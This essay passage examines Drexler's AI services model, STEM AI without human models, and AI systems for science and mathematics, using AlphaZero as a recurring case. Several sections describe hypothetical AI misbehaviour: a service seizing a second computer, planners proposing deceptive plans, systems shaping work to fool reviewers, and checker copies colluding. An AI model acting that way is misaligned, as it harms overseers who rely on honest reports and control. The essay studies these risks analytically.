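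Suppose a Go club wants a program that explains beginners' mistakes to them. In this model, several services would handle the request:

1. A consulting service asks the club what it wants, such as which languages the beginners speak.
2. A matching service looks for existing systems close to the task. It finds a strong Go program and a system that writes explanations.
3. A development service trains whatever is missing, perhaps a network that predicts which explanations beginners will understand.
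4. Other services test the combination, criticise it, and collect complaints after its release.

The club receives a program that does not change itself and contains no machinery for developing AI. If the program needs improving, the development services release a new version. Drexler pictures existing services as tiles that cover parts of a space of possible tasks. A request that no existing service covers goes to a development service, which is slower and more expensive but can handle a much wider range of tasks.

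Drexler's account of how AI would speed up its own progress has the same structure. If AI can eventually automate any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can eventually automate AI research. Designing chips, inventing training algorithms and writing benchmarks are loosely connected tasks, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. In the talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing a network's training settings would require human judgment, after which DeepMind published a paper on a method that chose them better than people did.

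In Drexler's model, the whole field accelerates as machines take over more of these tasks, but no system rewrites itself. In Yudkowsky's foom scenario, the improvement happens inside one AI. Drexler saw no obvious limit to how fast the distributed process could go, but he thought people could keep control of it. The products of basic research, such as better algorithms, do not act on the world directly and need little supervision. Applications do need human guidance, but developers have to find out what their customers want anyway.

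Drexler offered the model both as a description of how AI was developing and as a recommendation. He did not think it removed the danger from agents. Services that can build anything can also build a self-improving general agent, and he expected somebody to do so unless others prevented it. He hoped people would by then have superhuman services for security and defence. He also warned that criminals could use AI services and that companies could build addictive ones.

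### How much the Go programs contribute

Go plays a small part in the report. Drexler includes "beating Go masters" in a list of what AI services already do, along with translating languages, steering cars and recognising faces. In a chapter on combining neural networks with older kinds of software, he uses Go as an example of networks guiding a classical search method, and cites DeepMind's 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo. When he discusses how to match tasks with systems, he writes that it would be surprising if the same network design were best for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

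Only Drexler's remark about network designs comes close to being a premise of his model, and Go was an awkward example for it because DeepMind had borrowed AlphaGo Zero's network design from image recognition. Researchers have since used the transformer for text, images and speech. But two networks with the same design can learn entirely different things, so Drexler could drop the remark and keep the rest of his model.

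After the 2018 talk, a listener asked for concrete examples of the path to superhuman services, and Drexler began with AlphaZero, which he called "superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go". The blogger Scott Alexander then made Go part of the main argument in *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the report. He writes that Google Translate and AlphaGo are different AIs and that there is no reason to write one AI that does both jobs. He compares this with physical technology. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

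Alexander understates how much of AI research Drexler expects to be automated. He writes that human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. Drexler expects automation to become nearly complete as a natural result of ordinary work, with people moving from technical jobs to describing tasks and judging results.

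AlphaGo shows that a system can be superhuman at one hard task without being able to do others. But nobody had combined a Go program with other narrow systems to do something much broader, so AlphaGo cannot show that many such systems would together have general ability.

### Does strong optimisation remove other abilities?

Drexler had two general reasons to expect that a superhuman service would be harmless outside its task. One concerns optimisation, which means improving a system until it scores as high as possible on some measure. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes a system less capable in general and therefore less dangerous, whereas many writers on AI risk assumed that it makes a system more so. He writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Engineers who optimise for one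 purpose remove what that purpose does not need, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

The argument holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the performance measure penalizes the system for the resources it uses and for effects outside the task.

AlphaZero is as narrow as Drexler's argument implies, but because of its inputs rather than any pressure to save computing power. It could not translate French because it never received any French. Drexler makes this point separately in the report, saying that a system cannot learn what its inputs neither contain nor imply. AlphaZero's training objective did not penalise it for using computing power. DeepMind chose the size of the network and the number of simulations per move, and the program gained nothing by using less. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence for Drexler's claim about inputs, but almost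 none for his claim about optimisation.

A proper test would need a system that receives ample information about other subjects and loses its abilities in them as training continues. Roughly, training of this kind keeps an ability if it adds more points to the score than are deducted for it. Suppose one point is deducted for the computing power needed to use knowledge of chemistry. Optimisation would remove this knowledge from a Go program, where it adds nothing to the score, but would keep it in a program that translates textbooks if it added three points there.

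The same rule applies to dangerous abilities. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. That task includes understanding what keeps lonely people talking, so stronger optimisation would improve this ability. The argument therefore applies only to abilities that are useless for the task, which excludes harmful ones that are useful. Drexler also proposes penalising a system for effects that a model trained on records of human opinion predicts people will dislike. That could help, but safety would then depend on how accurate those predictions are.

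### Do limited goals remove the reason to seek power?

Drexler's other reason is that a highly intelligent AI can have a small goal, such as translating one sentence. This follows from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is usually cited as a warning that a brilliant AI might have a terrible or absurd goal. Bostrom claimed only that a wide range of goals leads to subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources, and Drexler thinks the important condition is that the goal concerns the future. Gaining resources takes time and effort, and it would not help a system that only has to translate the sentence it has been given.

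AlphaZero's goal seems limited in this way, because its value estimates concern only the result of the current game. But a goal with a narrow subject can still have no natural limit. Drexler acknowledges this when he cites Minsky's chess machine, which would turn all available resources into computers.

A deadline is not always enough either. Take a service that has an hour to work on a hard problem. It could first spend *t* minutes taking over a second computer, which would double its speed for the rest of the hour. Doing so pays if

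$$2(60 - t) > 60$$

which means that *t* must be less than 30. If the takeover lasts 40 minutes, the service gets through only 40 minutes' worth of work instead of 60. If it lasts ten minutes, the service gets through 100. A deadline thus gives protection only while gaining power uses up much of the available time, and a more capable system would need less of it. Charging for resources changes the calculation. If the second computer costs the equivalent of 50 minutes' work, even the ten-minute takeover leaves the service with a net 50, and it does better to stay on its own machine. Drexler's two arguments are therefore stronger together than apart.

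AlphaZero is not a test of the deadline or the charge, because its model of the world contains no other computer to take over. But it is evidence against the idea that great ability requires long-term goals, since DeepMind trained it to superhuman strength with an objective that ended with each game.

Drexler expected the same subgoals to appear in the economy as a whole. Useful software stays in use, companies compete to improve it, and successful products attract money and computers. He compared these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and denied that they amount to a will. This answers the worry that a collection of services would secretly be one agent, but it does less to address the fear that competition between companies could cause harm without anyone planning it.

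### The learning algorithm and the trained network

People who drew opposite lessons from AlphaZero were often thinking of different parts of it. Yudkowsky bases his case for fast takeoff on the learning algorithm, which worked for several games almost unchanged, while Alexander's comparison with Google Translate relies on the trained network, which could play only one game.

Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to solve problems. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. These abilities usually go together in humans, but software developers can separate them. The network AlphaZero used in its match against Stockfish had finished training and learned nothing from the games. In Drexler's terms, the learning algorithm belongs to development and the network is a product. A general learning algorithm makes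 it possible to acquire any skill, but each skill still takes data, time and computing power.

In the 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was even coherent. He asked what the reward would be for a system meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. He thought of these as separate tasks.

AlphaZero's narrow networks do not prove that AI will stay narrow, because the same algorithm can train a different network. The algorithm is general, but people had to supply a simulator, a scoring method and a suitable input format for every new game, so it does not prove that general AI is near. In Drexler's model, supplying these is also work for AI services. If services could do this for any task, the collection would have the generality that concerned Yudkowsky, even if every network in it were as narrow as AlphaZero's.

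### Would the services model have predicted AlphaGo Zero?

In a forum discussion of Drexler's report, a commenter raised Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, replied that the services model is nearly neutral on foom and compatible with very fast progress. He thought the model did not imply that AlphaGo Zero was impossible, though Yudkowsky's view plausibly gave more reason to expect it.

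They also discussed the more specific prediction that if a breakthrough relies on tricks that suit only one field, and large laboratories keep working on the problem, a system with a more general design will soon replace it. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero fit this pattern. Shah made the same prediction, but said that Drexler's model had inspired it more than anything by Yudkowsky or Bostrom had.

This confused the other user, who had understood the model to say that general systems bring poor returns. Shah replied that "general" can mean two things. He agreed that for a job that is only surgery, a specialised system would do better than one that understands the whole world, but said that developers can build specialised systems from very general parts. Google Translate, for example, only translates, but it uses a neural network trained on the whole task, which is a more general kind of part than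 software that first works out the grammar of each sentence. Shah added that he and Drexler probably disagreed about how important generality is.

On this reading, AlphaGo Zero is a general building block that DeepMind used to make a specialised product, and it gives little reason to prefer either view. Shah also wrote that foom in a world of services would mean automated research improving the whole "soup of services" so quickly that, from outside, it would resemble one AI improving itself. The soup would have no single goal, and people could still approve the steps with large consequences and monitor requests between services. AlphaGo Zero's speed is evidence about how fast such a process might run, but not about whether it would have a single goal.

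Shah's distinction leaves one way to test the comprehensive AI services model, even if results like this can be made to fit it. The model predicts that if specialised systems bring better returns than systems trained for all tasks together, developers will not end up relying on one trained system for most kinds of mental work.

### Can separate services compete with one system?

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single AI surpassed people at nearly everything. He doubted that the arrangement would last. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

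Many tasks do not divide neatly into separate services. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. He did not see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. He accepted that a strong AI might contain modules, but he expected training to find better divisions than human designers could, and he thought people might not be able to understand them. AlphaGo Zero is a small example in his favor. The engineers of the first AlphaGo had separated choosing moves from judging positions, while AlphaGo Zero, the stronger program, did both with one network.

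Ngo also observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, building them repeatedly is wasteful. Drexler had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. A driving system trained only on roads may respond badly to a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common on playgrounds. He concluded that the car should consult a separate component with broad knowledge of human behaviour. Training one network on roads, playgrounds and everything else also solves the problem, so the example supports broad knowledge but doesn't settle whether it should be in a separate component.

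Ngo also argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company saves time by removing the executive. The company might then give the system that coordinates its services an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Ngo thought such a coordinator would need broad knowledge and would have to follow its plans over long periods, so it would fit poorly with the idea of a bounded service.

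Shah answered some of this by arguing that machine translation shows a bounded service can have broad knowledge, and that several bounded services could share the coordinator's work. He also expected people to stay in charge of important decisions for a long time, much as he nearly always follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. Their oversight would slow decisions only a little, because the AI would do most of the thinking.

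Shah also sketched how limited services could carry out a long task together. One service spends an hour producing a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. At first he claimed that the combination would have no reason to seek power. A reader asked what would stop the planner from proposing a cure for cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might object. People could read and reject such a plan, the reader added, but somebody in a hurry to build an agent would skip that step. Shah conceded the point and said that the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service into its plan. He still thought this made the problem easier to address, and that checking plans might become normal practice if it was easy enough.

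Shah's own main worry was about training. He could see only one way the methods of the time would produce a system that plans over very long periods. Developers might use powerful reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, in a very complex environment where only long-term planning succeeds. Training could then produce a long-term planner without anyone designing it. He thought Drexler had not engaged with this possibility enough. Alexander raised almost the same possibility, using Go as his example. He thought an AI that trained itself in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo had trained itself on Go, might naturally develop drives like those of an agent.

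AlphaZero illustrates the worry because its training rewarded only the final result, so it learned to make early moves whose benefits came much later in the game. Those benefits could come no later than the end of the game. If the "game" were a company's performance over ten years, the same kind of training would favour whatever helped over that period, which could easily include gaining resources and avoiding interference. Drexler did discuss training in human-like environments, arguing that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals and that developers could extract the useful skills into a smaller system without the dangerous knowledge. But this assumes that developers notice the problem and are willing to take the extra step.

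### Language models and the services model

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he went back through the report chapter by chapter. He thought its abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although language models were nothing like what he had expected.

Drexler's largest concession was about specialisation. He had imagined a range of specialised systems, each providing its own service, but now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued in the report that an agent with every ability would be more complicated to build. In 2023 he wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He called it "far from reassuring" that a model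 that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent if told to.

He thought other parts had held up better. Language models learn a great deal about the world from text without having to act in it first, which made him less worried about extensive trial-and-error training. They can also predict what people approve of, as he had hoped. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and written instructions, and he concluded that being general makes a model easier to specialise.

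That description is fair, but it changes the model more than Drexler acknowledged. In the 2019 model, specialised services were general only as a collection. A single language model is already general, and developers narrow it for each job. The table compares the main claims with AlphaZero and with how companies build AI products in late 2026.

| Claim in the services model | AlphaZero | Products based on language models, 2026 |
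|---|---|---|
| Trained systems are specialised | True. Each game has its own network. | Mostly false. The same model does many kinds of work. |
| Using a system does not change it | True. The network stays fixed during a match. | Mostly true. The weights stay fixed between releases, but a model can pick up a new task from examples in its instructions. |
| Broad products combine separate components | Not tested. The program plays only one game at a time. | Partly true. Products combine models with search engines and other software, but often use several copies of one model. |
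| Tasks have limited time and resources | True. Each game ends. | Mostly true, but the tasks have become much longer. |
| Improvement comes from a whole research process | True. People designed each new version. | Mostly true. People still direct the research, but general models do a growing share of it. |

The prediction about returns to specialisation has failed for trained systems. Many of the separate products that companies sell for programming, research and customer service are the same model with different instructions and tools. Ngo's expectation that shared faculties would favour a unified system has proved more accurate. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic fits Drexler's view that AI would speed up research before any agent rewrote itself, although he expected many specialised tools to do the work.

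The use of copies also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, which is to have some AI systems check the work of others. To keep the checkers from colluding with the systems they check, Drexler's report recommends using many systems with different histories, knowledge and aims, and lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. A company that has one copy of a model review another copy's work gets less protection than Drexler intended. In 2023 he pointed out that developers can make copies differ through training and instructions, and need not let them communicate or remember earlier tasks. These measures help, but copies with different instructions still share most of their training and are likely to have the same blind spots.

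Developers can still limit the time and resources they give a general model. For example, a company can have a model translate one document and then end the session. But companies have a commercial reason to allow longer sessions, because customers pay more for an agent that finishes a long project by itself. Drexler also argued that a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep to its task, since a good translator has to understand history, chemistry and human motives. AlphaZero cannot support this claim, because it had no such knowledge to misuse.

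## From games to STEM AI: superhuman science without models of people

Drexler expected AI services to have considerable knowledge of people and still keep to their tasks. A more cautious plan is to keep that knowledge out of the system. AlphaGo Zero had no model of people, yet it played Go better than any human. If an AI could become superhuman at chemistry or mathematics in the same way, it might produce new medicines and proofs without the knowledge of people needed to deceive them.

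### Why a model of people is a risk

Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, gave the reasons for wanting such a machine in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human model" to mean anything in an AI that represents what people want or approve of, or that imitates how people think and behave. Most safety research at the time relied on human models, because human values are hard to write down and a system can learn something about them from feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on methods that didn't use human models.

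Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI knows how people judge it. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its public transport. Engineers first test the system on invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what makes people approve of a plan, it may have shaped the plan to win approval, so the reviewers' good impression is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

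To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half of the AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved plan is good is then 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. Now suppose the AI has learned the reviewers' tastes, so they approve 80% of its bad plans. The probability drops to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%, which is hardly better than the 50% the city could have assumed without any review.

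Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The higher the student's score, the less reliable it is as a measure of what the student knows. They admit that leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. If engineers reject flawed plans and keep adjusting the system until one passes, the process still favours plans that fool the reviewers. But this pressure acts only once per review, whereas a system that models its reviewers can apply it continually while it works.

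Their other main argument is that programmers' mistakes are worse in a system that knows a lot about people. Accidentally reversing the sign of an objective about solving puzzles produces a machine that avoids puzzles, but the same mistake in an objective about human welfare could produce one that seeks out whatever people most dread. A system with a good model of human psychology is also only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate people. And if an AI cares about human values, an outsider can try to extort it by threatening those values.

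Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people is more likely to contain parts that behave like agents, since people are agents. They think the second effect is probably small.

Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledged the difficulties of doing without models of people. Nearly every useful task contains some information about people. A transport system is meant for people to use, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Exact instructions tend to omit things that people care about, and modelling humans may be the best way to do some jobs well. Kumar and Garrabrant also could not say how anyone would use an AI that had mastered a task unrelated to people, such as proving theorems, to bring about a better future.

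Avoiding human models also makes supervision harder. If people inspect an AI's reasoning during training and reward the reasoning they approve of, the AI will tend to learn about those people. Keeping it ignorant of people therefore means giving up some supervision that might have made it safer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well people could supervise such a system, and in 2019 nobody had much evidence about that.

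### Hubinger's proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned this idea into something a laboratory could try. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed training an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, an approach he called STEM AI. Developers would use transparency tools, methods for inspecting what a neural network computes, to make sure that the AI never models anything outside this "sandbox". Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits of leaving people out.

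Hubinger assessed all 11 proposals by the same four standards, one of which is whether the training objective would be safe if the model pursued it perfectly. He thought STEM AI would probably fail this standard because, in the limit, the best possible solver of technical problems would acquire the usual instrumental goals, which would bring it into conflict with people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts the standard illustration from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to help it do so.

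How serious this is depends on which STEM subjects the model is trained on. Minsky's chess machine could seek more computers only if its model of the world included computers. Pure mathematics contains no information about the machine that runs the program, so a model trained only on pure mathematics would have almost as little information about that machine as AlphaZero. A model trained to design chips and power stations, by contrast, would have information about computers and what they need, even if its training data included nothing about human psychology.

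Another of Hubinger's standards is whether training produces a model that stays in its sandbox. He pointed out that a model could reason only about technical problems and still create other models that reason about other things. For example, researchers might ask a STEM AI for a better method of finding patterns in data, then run the learning program it designs on hospital records. That program would model patients even though the STEM AI never did. Hubinger suggested either keeping the model free of any process that searches for the best way to reach a goal, or allowing only processes that judge each output by a fixed standard and ignore its consequences. He hoped that leaving out human models would make either rule easier to enforce.

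Making inspection with transparency tools part of training brings back the model of people that STEM AI is meant to exclude. If engineers use the tools only to inspect a finished system, and discard it when they find a problem, the system learns little about them.

The remaining two standards concern competition. The first is whether a laboratory with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead, and the second is whether the system would do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger thought the first would depend on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. On the second, a system confined to technical subjects could not do most jobs. But advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be more valuable than everything else AI could offer, and might give their owner enough power to take time making other kinds of AI safe.

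Hubinger's last objection was that STEM AI could not help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI would be safe only if it did not. Of his 11 proposals, only STEM AI had this defect. It could therefore make the world more dangerous by speeding up the technology for building advanced AI without improving anyone's understanding of how to control it. He suggested using it for applications that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain into software), but he was not sure this would work. The suggestion also conflicts with the plan to avoid models of people, since an emulated brain is the most complete such model possible.

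### Where Go comes in

Hubinger's section on STEM AI does not mention Go, and neither do Kumar and Garrabrant, though later readers could easily assume that AlphaGo Zero inspired the idea. Hubinger's examples of progress are theorem proving and protein folding. The closest Kumar and Garrabrant come to mentioning Go is a remark that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

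The link is therefore mostly implicit. DeepMind came closest to making it when it named protein folding in 2017 as a possible use for AlphaGo Zero's techniques, but it was talking about the reach of the method and not about safety. Put together, the two lines of thought give an argument like this:

1. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without any human games.
2. Scientific and mathematical facts, like the rules of Go, do not depend on what people think of them.
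3. So an AI could become superhuman at science without human data.
4. An AI without human data has no model of people, and is safer for it.

"Human data" can mean data that people worked to collect or data that shows how people think. A measured protein structure is human data only in the first sense, since it took someone months of laboratory work but reveals nothing about how people think. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned with the second sense, which includes ordinary prose. STEM AI can use any number of laboratory measurements, but it has to avoid text, speech and video that show what people believe and how they react.

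Applying the same approach to science also requires more than facts that don't depend on opinion. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator and an instant, exact score, both of which are rare in science.

### Four successors

DeepMind later built several systems for science and mathematics, and four of them test how far the argument holds. The table lists what each one learned from, what checked its answers, and one of its best-known results.

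| System | Training data | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Protein sequences and about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured | Comparison with measured structures | Median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test, close to laboratory accuracy |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Its own games and randomly generated examples | Exact arithmetic | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4-by-4 matrices, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 |
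| AlphaProof (2024) | Code and mathematical text, human-written formal proofs, then its own attempts at proofs | Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | None of its own. It uses general language models trained on human text | A scoring program for each problem | 48 multiplications instead of 49 for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers |

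AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its components. DeepMind could not train it by self-play because no program can work out a protein's true shape quickly and reliably enough to check its predictions. It learned from structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over about half a century, and partly from its own most confident predictions. The archive took an enormous amount of human labour to build, but AlphaFold 2 did not need to learn from human writing. That makes it the best evidence for Hubinger's hope that a purely technical system could be very valuable, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it only predicts structures, so it is far from a general solver of scientific problems.

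AlphaTensor is the closest relative of AlphaZero. Its task is to find ways of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. A three-dimensional array of numbers, $\mathcal{T}$, can represent the whole operation, and every valid method is a way of writing that array as a sum of simple terms:

$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{v}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{w}^{(r)}$$

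Each term stands for one multiplication. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ determines which entries of the first matrix go into it, $\mathbf{v}$ does the same for the second matrix, and $\mathbf{w}$ determines where the product ends up. A method with $R$ terms needs $R$ multiplications. DeepMind turned the search for a method into a single-player game. The array $\mathcal{T}$ is the starting position, each move subtracts one term, and the player wins when only zeros are left. Each move lowers the score by one point, so the player gets the highest score by finding the method with the fewest multiplications.

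The method taught in schools uses eight multiplications to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. AlphaTensor discovered a method that uses 47, without any human examples of good methods. The argument from Go holds here as stated, because multiplying matrices is as closed a task as Go.

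AlphaProof also uses a search in the style of AlphaZero, with Lean checking the proofs. But DeepMind did not start it from random weights. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game because even a game between two very weak players has a winner, whereas a very weak prover almost never finds a proof to learn from. If a proof takes ten steps and random choice gets each step right one time in a thousand, only one attempt in 10<sup>30</sup> succeeds. A Go player also chooses among at most 361 points, while a step in a proof can be almost any line of text.

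DeepMind therefore started with a language model trained on code and mathematical writing, then trained it further on proofs by human users of Lean. The prover also needed a constant supply of new problems to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. DeepMind had another language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together scored 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

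The text used to train AlphaProof was mostly mathematics and code, which reveal less about people than novels or internet arguments do. It is only a partial case of STEM AI without models of people, because it started from human writing, even though its proofs are checked without relying on human opinion.

AlphaEvolve uses a general language model to propose changes to a computer program. A scoring program measures how well each new version does, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using fewer than the 49 multiplications that Strassen's method needs. AlphaTensor, which was built specifically to find matrix multiplication methods, had beaten 49 only in arithmetic with 0 and 1.

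Mathematicians then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several fields. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. He also noticed that the system did better when its instructions included encouragement, such as "You can do this". He did not know why. There is no reason to expect the same effect in AlphaTensor, which never learned what encouragement is.

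DeepMind used more human text in the systems that handle a wider range of problems. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaTensor each solve one kind of problem and were trained without prose. AlphaProof can attempt any problem that can be stated in Lean, and AlphaEvolve can attempt any problem whose solutions a program can score.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2020 Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do on hard technical problems. In mathematics, the answer came within about six months in 2026.

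In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only barely faster than $n$. The model constructed arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI stressed that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, and that the company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, targeted it at this problem or surrounded it with software for searching through proof strategies.

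A result from a more specialised system followed within a day. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks every step. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems. It resembles AlphaProof more than OpenAI's model does, though it also relies on language models.

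The results that followed were larger, and nearly all of them came from the companies' main models. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, during the World Cup final in July. The AI was Anthropic's Claude, used by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century. In August, an internal version of OpenAI's next major model solved ten open problems for about $2,000 of computation in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

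In September OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. About 10,000 copies of a new internal model worked in the group that found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. A month later OpenAI released hundreds of results from the same model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems attempted.

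On November 20, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct.

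Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, records that the company Harmonic released a specialised prover called Aristotle in October 2025, and that Axiom, a company with similar aims, opened the same month. Neither company produced the results above. Anyone who expected superhuman mathematics to come from a system like AlphaZero, trained without human text, would have been wrong about every one of those results.

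### Why the models with human text won

Much of the explanation seems to be that these models could draw on the mathematics people had already done. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who studied the unit-distance proof, attributed it to superhuman patience and a familiarity with a vast range of existing techniques. Marcus quotes this assessment in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* as a reason for scepticism about the result, but it also fairly describes what human text contributed. AlphaZero had patience too, but the familiarity came from training on human text. The techniques used in this proof included methods from algebraic number theory, which few people would have thought of applying to points on a flat surface.

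Anthropic published a more detailed account of how a smaller result, about the Riemann hypothesis, was found. In August, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's relevant zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Claude's first 650 ideas did not work. On the next attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. The successful idea combined a recent series of papers with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude then downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result.

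The later proof of the full hypothesis also had a human starting point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

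AlphaGo Zero did not need human games because it could rediscover everything useful in them within days. Mathematics is different because its techniques are far more numerous and took far longer to develop. A system could in principle rediscover them too, since a theorem's truth does not depend on anyone's opinion, but a model that has read the literature does not have to.

Training on human text also has disadvantages, one of which recalls AlphaGo Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero. Claude's early responses to Sumner expressed doubt that it could make progress, and Anthropic thinks it may have picked this up from training text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI. Sumner mostly sent it messages such as "keep going". Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* likewise reports that OpenAI's model proved the cycle double cover conjecture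 after the prompt told it not to give up. A prover trained without human text would not need this encouragement. Mathematicians who worked on the unit-distance problem had also mostly shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true, which is one reason they had put less effort into looking for a counterexample. Human habits did more harm than good in Go, but in mathematics the benefit of learning from people has so far been much larger than the harm.

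### What is left of STEM AI

Hubinger wanted to know whether a laboratory could build STEM AI without giving up its lead. On the evidence of 2026, it probably could not. A laboratory that had refused to train on human text would have lacked the kind of model behind every major result of the year in mathematics, the subject where human text should be easiest to do without. In experimental science, it would also have lacked a fast, exact way to check its answers.

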